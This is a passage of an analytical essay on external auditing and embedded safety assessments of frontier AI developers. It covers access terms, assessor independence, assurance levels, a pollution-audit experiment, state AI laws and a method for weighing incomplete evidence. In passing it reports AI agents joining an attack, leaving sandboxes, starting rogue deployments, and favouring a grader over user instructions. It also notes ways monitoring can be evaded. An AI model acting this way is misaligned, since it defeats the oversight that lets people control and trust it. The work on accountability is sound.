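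Apollo would have much better odds if any of the ten could talk to it privately. The agreement lets them contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Someone who wants to report a problem without telling the company has little reason to contact Apollo this way.

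#### The attestation rule

Apollo can publish what it learns in discussions with employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a good case for this rule, since employees can misremember or repeat rumours, and an attestation commits the whole company to a statement that outsiders can later hold against it. But a company can also be sincerely wrong, as Anthropic was in its first answer to METR in 2025 about pressure on its model's chain of thought.

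The rule also gives OpenAI a say over evidence it didn't write. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs are available, Apollo can check them and publish. Otherwise, OpenAI has to confirm the claim before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, the public learns only that it declined.

Like any other silence, a refusal to confirm a fact is informative only if OpenAI would refuse more often when the fact is damaging than when it is harmless. A developer could therefore make its refusals less informative by refusing routinely. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and received, if its agreement allows that.

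### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several safety researchers complained that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

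Internal messages would be especially useful for judging a developer's readiness to act. System records might show that an alarm went off, while messages might show that staff discussed it and decided to carry on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Messages also contain personal and irrelevant material, so a developer has some reason to restrict access to them. It could still let assessors search the channels where staff handle incidents.

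Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate. It also notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and use what it learns to help establish best practices. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally.

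The lack of agreed standards, which Anthropic also noted in September, explains why terms vary between companies better than it explains why OpenAI offered less than it had promised. Altman's pledge set its own standard, access like an employee's, and Anthropic had given METR something close to that a month before OpenAI announced its programme. Assessors have also started to write rules, and Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

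In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI describes the programme as supporting a different promise, its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several AI companies signed this voluntary agreement in September. The accord includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it, so it is much easier to meet than Altman's pledge. Thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord, but concludes that it does not satisfy the pledge. That conclusion seems right. The public should learn more from four imperfect assessments than from none, and OpenAI describes them as only a first phase. For now, though, the pledge is not evidence of how open OpenAI is.

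### Three dismissed researchers

Employees may also be less willing to talk to assessors after OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. About a week later, they gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. All three had worked closely with outsiders or on the evidence outsiders would need. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo.

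In the letter, they answer accusations including leaking, improper dealings with outsiders and access to an executive's email. They deny giving The Information material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior staff supported the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to end this access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

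The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, from people with reputations to defend. A developer must be able to dismiss staff who leak secrets, and we can't tell from the letter whether OpenAI had good grounds. But the effect on assessors depends less on who was right than on what the remaining employees believe. If they think colleagues lost their jobs partly for talking to outsiders, they will be careful around Apollo, especially since Apollo must involve OpenAI before it hears from anyone not on the list.

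The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take the company little effort and would help assessors interpret an employee's silence. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. In November OpenAI signed a smaller agreement with METR than METR had proposed, but connecting this to the dismissals would be a guess.

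### Commercial independence

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded assessors to be "meaningfully independent". By mid-October the letter had more than 200 signatures. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an assessor, the assessor should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment that depends on its findings. The signatories also want assessors to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

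Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests. According to Anthropic (2025), it and Accenture formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, with training on it for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An alarming report about Claude from Accenture's assessors might make its consultants' work harder to sell.

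The letter does not rule out developers paying their assessors, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such assessments. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Its requirements for assessors include financial and operational independence from the company they assess. Whether Accenture meets them is debatable, because the firm is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but its assessment work there depends on Anthropic's money.

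Accenture also has some incentives to be strict. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that it plans to work with other AI developers too, and a reputation for leniency could make its assessments worthless to the public. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture's experience with business customers may also help it spot problems that a research nonprofit would miss. Still, its favourable findings deserve less weight than similar findings from an assessor with nothing to sell.

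Assessors can face doubts about their independence even if they avoid company money. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In Goodfire's case, the worry is a possible sale. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may mean Goodfire is unusually independent-minded, but it might receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

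### When the first results are due

The four OpenAI agreements were too new to judge by their results at the end of November 2026. Transluce was due to start in early December, so its six weeks should end in mid-January 2027. If Apollo began soon after the announcement, its four months will run until about mid-March. Both will also need time to write their reports and discuss redactions with OpenAI. This stage could be slow, given the ten-week wait after the summer pilot.

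At Anthropic, METR has the right to publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Its November report on research speed doesn't test the new terms, because it came from the separate project. A better test will come when the embedded team wants to publish something Anthropic would rather keep private.

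## What a full audit would need

The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic work on terms they negotiated with the companies, and the law does not guarantee those terms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes what an auditor would need to check a whole developer, including one trying to deceive the auditor.

### What would count as an audit

Under their definition, an auditor verifies the company's own claims about safety and security and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information, so even a good test of a public chatbot doesn't qualify as an audit.

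A company that faithfully followed a weak safety framework would pass an audit limited to verification. Evaluation against an outside standard could expose the weakness, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few such standards. Most of these laws just require a company to have a policy.

The proposal covers misuse by criminals, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The auditor would examine the company's models and surrounding software, its computing hardware and its governance. Examining the hardware can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. If a company has enough chips for ten large training runs and can account for only eight, the auditor can ask how it used the remaining capacity.

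The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes only models in its definition of the frontier, while the auditing proposal also includes the systems that companies build around them. The proposal is mainly about developers that keep their model weights secret, so it fits open-weight developers such as DeepSeek less well.

### What other industries learned

Many industries accepted outside checks only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation leaders, by contrast, supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought flying couldn't reach its commercial potential without them.

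Financial auditing is the closest parallel. Accountants routinely read a company's private books and publish an opinion that outsiders rely on, so secrecy needn't prevent an audit. But auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on dependence on a few large clients. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with only four clients of equal size would get 25% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

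After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

### Four levels of assurance

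The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion. They don't measure how safe the company is, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, its chain of thought, some internal documents and key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, other systems, any deliberate concealment |
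| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and computing use, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Every model in full, training data, all relevant staff, safety-related messages, major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
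| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs of the whole infrastructure, hardware samples, sites and staff at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. It might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers can learn little about the rest of the company from such a finding, and it soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

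At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. It also reads records of how staff escalated warnings, where an auditor might have found OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let a test continue. A level 2 audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it.

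A level 3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Level 4 borrows methods from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and reward employees who reported hidden computing power. The United States and China might need level 4 audits to trust an agreement on AI safety.

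Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began quickly. METR's current arrangement at Anthropic matches or exceeds a level 2 audit in staff access and length, but it falls short of level 3 because Anthropic withholds model architecture by default.

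### Access to the model, to information and to time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and the time available to test it.

With black-box access to a model, an evaluator can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access shows all of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

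Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but one who can read the model's word probabilities can directly calculate how likely that answer is. Even a 0.01% rate matters for a popular product, because a million such requests would produce about 100 dangerous answers.

A full audit would need information about the system, including the training data, the safeguards and the results of the company's own tests. If an attack fails, an evaluator who knows how the filters work can better judge whether the model lacked the ability or a filter stopped it. This helps prevent both false alarms and missed dangers.

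The time evaluators get with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. With more time, evaluators can fix faulty tests and design new ones for the particular model. An evaluator given all of a model's weights for three days may not have time to use them, so anyone who reports "deep access" should state how deep it was in each of the three respects.

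### A remedy for each distortion

A register of tests would help an auditor find unreported results. Before running a test, the developer would record the method and the passing score with a body it doesn't control. If it never reported the result, the entry would stay open, much as unpublished antidepressant trials showed up in the FDA's files. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their own evaluations in advance, and developers could do the same with their tests. A developer could still run a test without registering it. Records of computing use should reveal a large unregistered test, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

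The auditor should draw its own random sample of transcripts rather than rely on examples the developer picks. Suppose 2% of a developer's transcripts show an agent disobeying instructions. A random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample chosen by the developer might include none. However, random sampling often misses rare events. If only one transcript in 10,000 shows an agent attacking another company, a random sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including such a transcript. The auditor therefore also needs to search the full records using terms it chooses itself.

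Coached accounts are harder to deal with, because nobody can register a conversation in advance. The auditor should choose interviewees from a full staff list and meet them without a manager present. It can ask several people separately about the same event and compare their answers with messages sent at the time. Employees may still be afraid to talk, so Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers.

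A developer that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Suppose a company's monitoring is inadequate 30% of the time but always works on the day of an announced inspection. Inspectors who announce their visits will never find the problem, but those who make four surprise visits on unrelated days have a 76% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.7⁴).

Finally, if the developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This partly restores the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, because the auditor knows that the records exist.

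### The Gujarat experiment

All these remedies rely on the auditor wanting to find problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much that motivation depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. This happened even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

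The experiment included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
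- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers had engineers recheck a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms.

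Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The reform also did little about plants that avoided auditing, since about 30% of plants in both groups filed no report in a typical year.

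### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives should carry over well. An auditor that needs a client's approval to get its next job has a reason to be lenient, even if it is certified and competent. Refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because the auditor still depends on the company for access.

In an AI version of the experiment, someone other than the developer would assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money for the audit could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But the proposal doesn't specify a funding source, and there is little evidence about which works best.

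Rewarding auditors for accuracy would be harder with AI models than with chimney emissions. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, which they can compare with a legal limit. Competent auditors can disagree about a model's tendency to deceive people, and there is no agreed limit for it. Paying auditors to match a second team's findings might penalize a team that noticed something new.

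Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and for some specialised subjects there may be only one or two qualified assessors. Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or have its electricity cut off. Without comparable penalties, honest AI audits might inform the public but not change what developers do.

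### Objections to full audits

#### Leaks and security

Auditors might leak trade secrets or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues point out that even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

Other industries handle similar risks with background checks, on-site reading rooms, and accounts that expire automatically and record every file opened. A company can also divide its most sensitive material among several auditors. These measures don't eliminate the risk, but developers already trust many of their own employees with the same information.

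Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that its operator can't look into, can protect both sides' secrets. The auditor puts in the questions, the developer puts in the model, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK's AI institute have tried this with a system called PySyft, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

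Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company might use one to show, for example, that a model had not changed since its audit. The technique is still too slow to use on the largest models. It also proves only the exact statement someone thought to specify, so it can't replace an auditor who looks around and asks questions.

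#### Cost and the shortage of auditors

An audit costs money and takes time from staff who may be hard to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Even a level 1 audit could deter a small start-up from launching a product.

The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. They couldn't meet the demand if every developer wanted a high-level audit, although they could probably manage the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and combining large professional firms with small specialist groups. This would take time, and a legal requirement that came too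 early could encourage auditors to produce rushed, poor reports.

#### False assurance

A clean audit may lead people to think a company is safer than the auditor meant to say. Financial auditing has long had this problem, as the public often thinks an audit rules out fraud. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

Brundage and colleagues reply that each report should state its assurance level, what the auditor left out and when the conclusions would lapse. If a developer gave an audited model a powerful new tool, for instance, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change. This would help careful readers, but many customers will hear only that the company passed.

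I think false assurance is the most serious objection, because a bad audit can be worse than none if people believe it. Gujarat's regulator knew that its audits were unreliable and largely ignored them, but a hospital choosing an AI system might not know that an audit was unreliable.

### What the law required in December 2026

A developer whose only duty is to publish still controls most of the evidence. Requiring it to admit an auditor gives someone else a chance to check that evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between laws that require disclosure and the new Illinois law, which adds independent verification.

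| Law or agreement | Duty to publish or report | Duty to admit an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Similar, plus a redacted audit report | A yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessments and documentation, partly for regulators only | If the European Commission orders an evaluation, or under the voluntary code |
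| White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law closely follows the California and New York model but adds a compulsory audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits don't start until 1 January 2028, so none of the three state laws yet requires a developer to give an auditor access.

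The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can ban copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important failures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

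The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

This is a real improvement on publication alone, but it falls well short of the proposal. The audit checks compliance with a framework the developer writes, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The audit rules don't mention staff interviews, surprise visits or rechecks by a second auditor. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again.

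The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation, which is about the estimated cost of a level 2 audit, and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, but it investigates only when needed, so developers don't face a regular audit. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also arrange independent evaluations, including after release, at least when they can find qualified assessors. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the Act.

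Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a minor update might need only black-box access and minimal information, while a model with a leap in abilities might need white-box access and comprehensive information.

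The White House accord's promise of independent evaluation is not legally binding, so a company that signed it could turn an auditor away without breaking the law.

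## How to weigh strengths against weaknesses

Outsiders now have several kinds of evidence about AI developers. The table compares the main cases from 2026.

| Case | Who chose the evidence | Who decided what to publish | What outsiders learned | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Mostly the companies, through what they published | The Future of Life Institute | How nine companies' documents and public records compare | Whether staff follow the documents |
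| Frontier Risk Report | METR chose the tests, and four companies wrote the answers to its questions | METR, apart from details the companies removed | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Which company had the weakest safeguards, and whether any company had quietly left |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI set the scope and supplied the transcripts | The investigators, apart from details OpenAI removed | Why hundreds of agents joined the attack | How good OpenAI's safeguards were, and how training had produced the behaviour |
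| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | The state, from what it could obtain | The state, and later the court | An allegation of more than 80 losses of control | What those incidents were, and whether the state can prove its case |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed | METR, mostly from data Anthropic supplied | METR, after extensive removals by Anthropic | Models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier | Most of the evidence behind that figure |
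| Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic | The assessors, within the access each developer agreed to | Depends on the agreement | Little so far | Whether the assessors can publish something the developer dislikes |

No outsider in these cases both chose all the evidence and published it freely. The cases with the deepest access also have the narrowest scope. The AI Safety Index compares nine companies almost entirely from the outside, while METR spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic to answer one main question. Judging a whole company requires combining evidence that differs in subject, date and reliability.

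### What counts as a strength or a weakness

A strength is evidence that a developer with good control of a risk would be much more likely to produce than one with poor control. A weakness is the reverse. The main question about a strength is how hard it would be to fake or reverse, because a careless developer can copy anything that is easy to do.

Promises are the easiest evidence for a company to produce, and it can weaken them later, as four leading developers did with their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for what companies do. A promise is stronger evidence if breaking it would hurt the company, for instance because it is part of a contract. Precise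 promises are also useful because outsiders can tell when a company breaks them.

Procedures cost more, since somebody has to staff them, but the developer may seldom follow them. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable as a document, according to the Future of Life Institute, but Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes with assessors and disclosing conflicts of interest. The protocols sound sensible but had no track record when OpenAI announced them. A record of a procedure in use, such as the minutes of a meeting that delayed a launch, is much better evidence than the procedure itself.

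Test results are hard to fabricate, because that would be fraud and many employees might notice, but a developer can easily choose which ones to publish. Five published passes mean little if there were ten tests. A result therefore counts for more if an outsider chose the test or if the developer allowed an unfavourable result to be published. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists an example from Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. This is a weakness in the models, but the finding is also some evidence that OpenAI lets outsiders look for weaknesses.

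Conduct under pressure is usually the best evidence, because few companies would give up money, time or reputation just for show when an easier course is available. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is evidence about those two uses, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic can contain its own agents. It also doesn't settle how well the company oversees military use. When pressed about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, though he maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines.

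Giving up money to keep a safety rule can be much stronger evidence than making a promise. Suppose 95% of sound developers and 85% of unsound ones would publish a certain promise. The likelihood ratio for the promise is then only about 1.1. Suppose also that 30% of sound developers and 3% of unsound ones would at some point give up a large contract over a safety rule. The ratio for a developer that has done so is 10. For one that hasn't, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.7, which is only mild evidence against it, since it may never have faced the choice.

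Good conduct is stronger evidence when it comes before outside pressure. A company that stops a project before anyone outside knows of a problem gives up work it could have continued. After a public scandal, reform may be the least damaging option left. ITPro writes that political pressure forced OpenAI to let in embedded assessors, so the programme is better evidence of what OpenAI will accept under pressure than of what it would do unprompted.

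Companies rarely fake weaknesses, so the main thing to judge is how hard they are to fix. A developer can write a missing policy in a few weeks. Changing a team that is used to dismissing alarms, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, will probably take much longer. The dismissed alarm is therefore the more serious weakness, even though an outsider can spot a missing policy more easily.

### Candour and control of risk

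A developer can be frank about poor control of a risk, as OpenAI was in its August report on the Hugging Face attack, or secretive about good control. If an assessor adds together scores for frankness and control, a company can make up for a leaky sandbox by describing the leak honestly, even though the sandbox still leaks.

It is better to treat a company's candour, or lack of it, as a reason to trust or distrust its other evidence. Candour also indirectly helps the company control risks, because outsiders can point out a mistake only if they know about it. But this benefit comes later, and only if the company listens to them.

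Candour also comes in degrees. In the study of research speed, Anthropic redacted heavily but let METR publish a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because readers can see roughly what is missing, but the table isn't evidence that Anthropic has its risks under control.

### A procedure for weighing the evidence

1. Name the risk and the claim. "This company is safe" is too vague to check. "In the past six months, staff stopped every agent that left its sandbox within an hour" is something that records could confirm or refute.
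2. List the evidence that a sound developer should have, before looking at what this developer has published.
3. Mark each item as favourable, unfavourable or missing.
4. Discount the favourable items for selection.
5. Decide which strengths can offset which weaknesses, and write down why.
6. Report a range that allows for the missing items.
7. Name the access that would narrow the range.

An assessor should write the list before reading the company's documents. Someone who starts with a system card will tend to judge the company on the topics it chose to cover. The list can draw on past incidents, other developers' disclosures and proposals for audits. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, would look at internal deployment, information security and how the company makes decisions about safety. For the claim about sandboxes, the list might include an outsider's attempt to break out, a log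 of alarms and staff response times, and the name of the person who can stop a test.

Marking items can go wrong. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The survey covered only 16 employees, so each answer counted for about six percentage points, and a "no" presumably supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. METR called the error a significant issue and said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original version.

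Because a developer chooses which evidence to disclose, an assessor can ask whether a careless developer could easily have produced the same evidence. If so, the assessor can reasonably treat it as missing. A promise in a system card to monitor internal agents closely would count as missing, while a monitoring log that an outsider had sampled at random could count in the developer's favour.

### How to give a range

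Suppose an assessor lists 20 items for a hypothetical developer and finds nine favourable, three unfavourable and eight missing. Without further assumptions, the assessor can say only that the favourable share of all 20 items lies between 45% and 85%. The lower figure (9 out of 20) applies if all eight missing items are unfavourable, and the higher (17 out of 20) if all eight are favourable. Of the 12 disclosed items, 75% are favourable, but that figure is not a reliable score for the company because it leaves out the missing items.

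Statisticians and economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2003) starts *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* with the problem of missing outcomes. He points out that drawing conclusions about a population always requires assumptions as well as data. A range of this kind shows how much we can conclude before assuming anything about the missing part.

The lecture notes *Partial Identification* give an example about house sales. Nobody can observe whether a house would have sold if its owner never put it on the market. All of these houses might have sold, or none, so the range of possible sale rates is as wide as the share of houses never put on the market. Similarly, 40% of the developer's items are missing, so its range is 40 percentage points wide.

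A company that decides what to disclose is unlikely to decide at random, so the more believable assumption is that the hidden items are no better on average than the visible ones. At most six of the eight hidden items would then be favourable, which gives a range of 45% to 75%. The best case, 75%, is also the single estimate we would get by assuming that items are missing at random, which means that the hidden ones are as good on average as the visible ones.

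The middle of the range isn't a best guess, because we don't know whether the true value is close to the upper or the lower end, as Imbens and Manski explain in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. Measuring the 12 visible items more carefully would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the other eight.

Now suppose the assessor gains access to the company and obtains six of the eight missing items. Two are favourable and four are unfavourable.

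| Evidence | Favourable | Unfavourable | Missing | Possible favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had disclosed | 9 | 3 | 8 | 45–85% |
| After the assessor obtains six more items | 11 | 7 | 2 | 55–65% |

The range is now a quarter as wide, and the original figure of 75% lies outside it. Only 33% of the new items are favourable, compared with 75% of the old ones. This suggests that the developer disclosed its better material, although six items is a small sample. If the developer had chosen the 12 disclosed items at random from these 18, the other six would still have turned out at least this badly about 12% of the time.

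Discounting also widens the range. If two of the nine favourable items were statements that any company could make, the assessor would count seven items as favourable, three as unfavourable and ten as missing. The bottom of the range would fall to 35%, but the top would stay at 85% because the company may really be doing what it says.

The range depends on which items the assessor puts on the list. If the assessor had read the company's documents first and added five items the company did well on, the range would have been 56% to 88%, even though the company was no different. Publishing the list in advance would make such additions easy to spot and let other people argue about what belongs on it.

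A range that accounts for missing evidence differs from an ordinary confidence interval. METR's interval for Anthropic's rate of improvement, for example, doesn't account for evidence that METR never saw. Members of the public also can't see the redacted evidence, so they should probably be less certain than METR was.

### Which access would help

Saying which missing items matter most and what evidence would settle them is more useful than a general demand for transparency, which gives a company little to respond to. For the invented developer, one log of alarms and response times might settle three of the eight missing items, and private interviews with on-call staff might settle two more. With requests this specific, a company could hardly object that it didn't know what the assessor wanted, and a refusal would be easier to interpret.

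Assessors have begun to request specific kinds of access. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Most outside testing falls well short of that. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the lowest of the four levels in the auditing proposal roughly matches current practice. It also reports that employees of leading AI companies have donated to the institute, which promotes independent audits, so some insiders evidently think that outsiders see too little.

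### Which strengths can offset which weaknesses

Counting strengths and weaknesses treats them all as equally important, which they rarely are. Most assessors therefore grade several areas and combine the grades. The rule for combining them can determine which company ranks highest.

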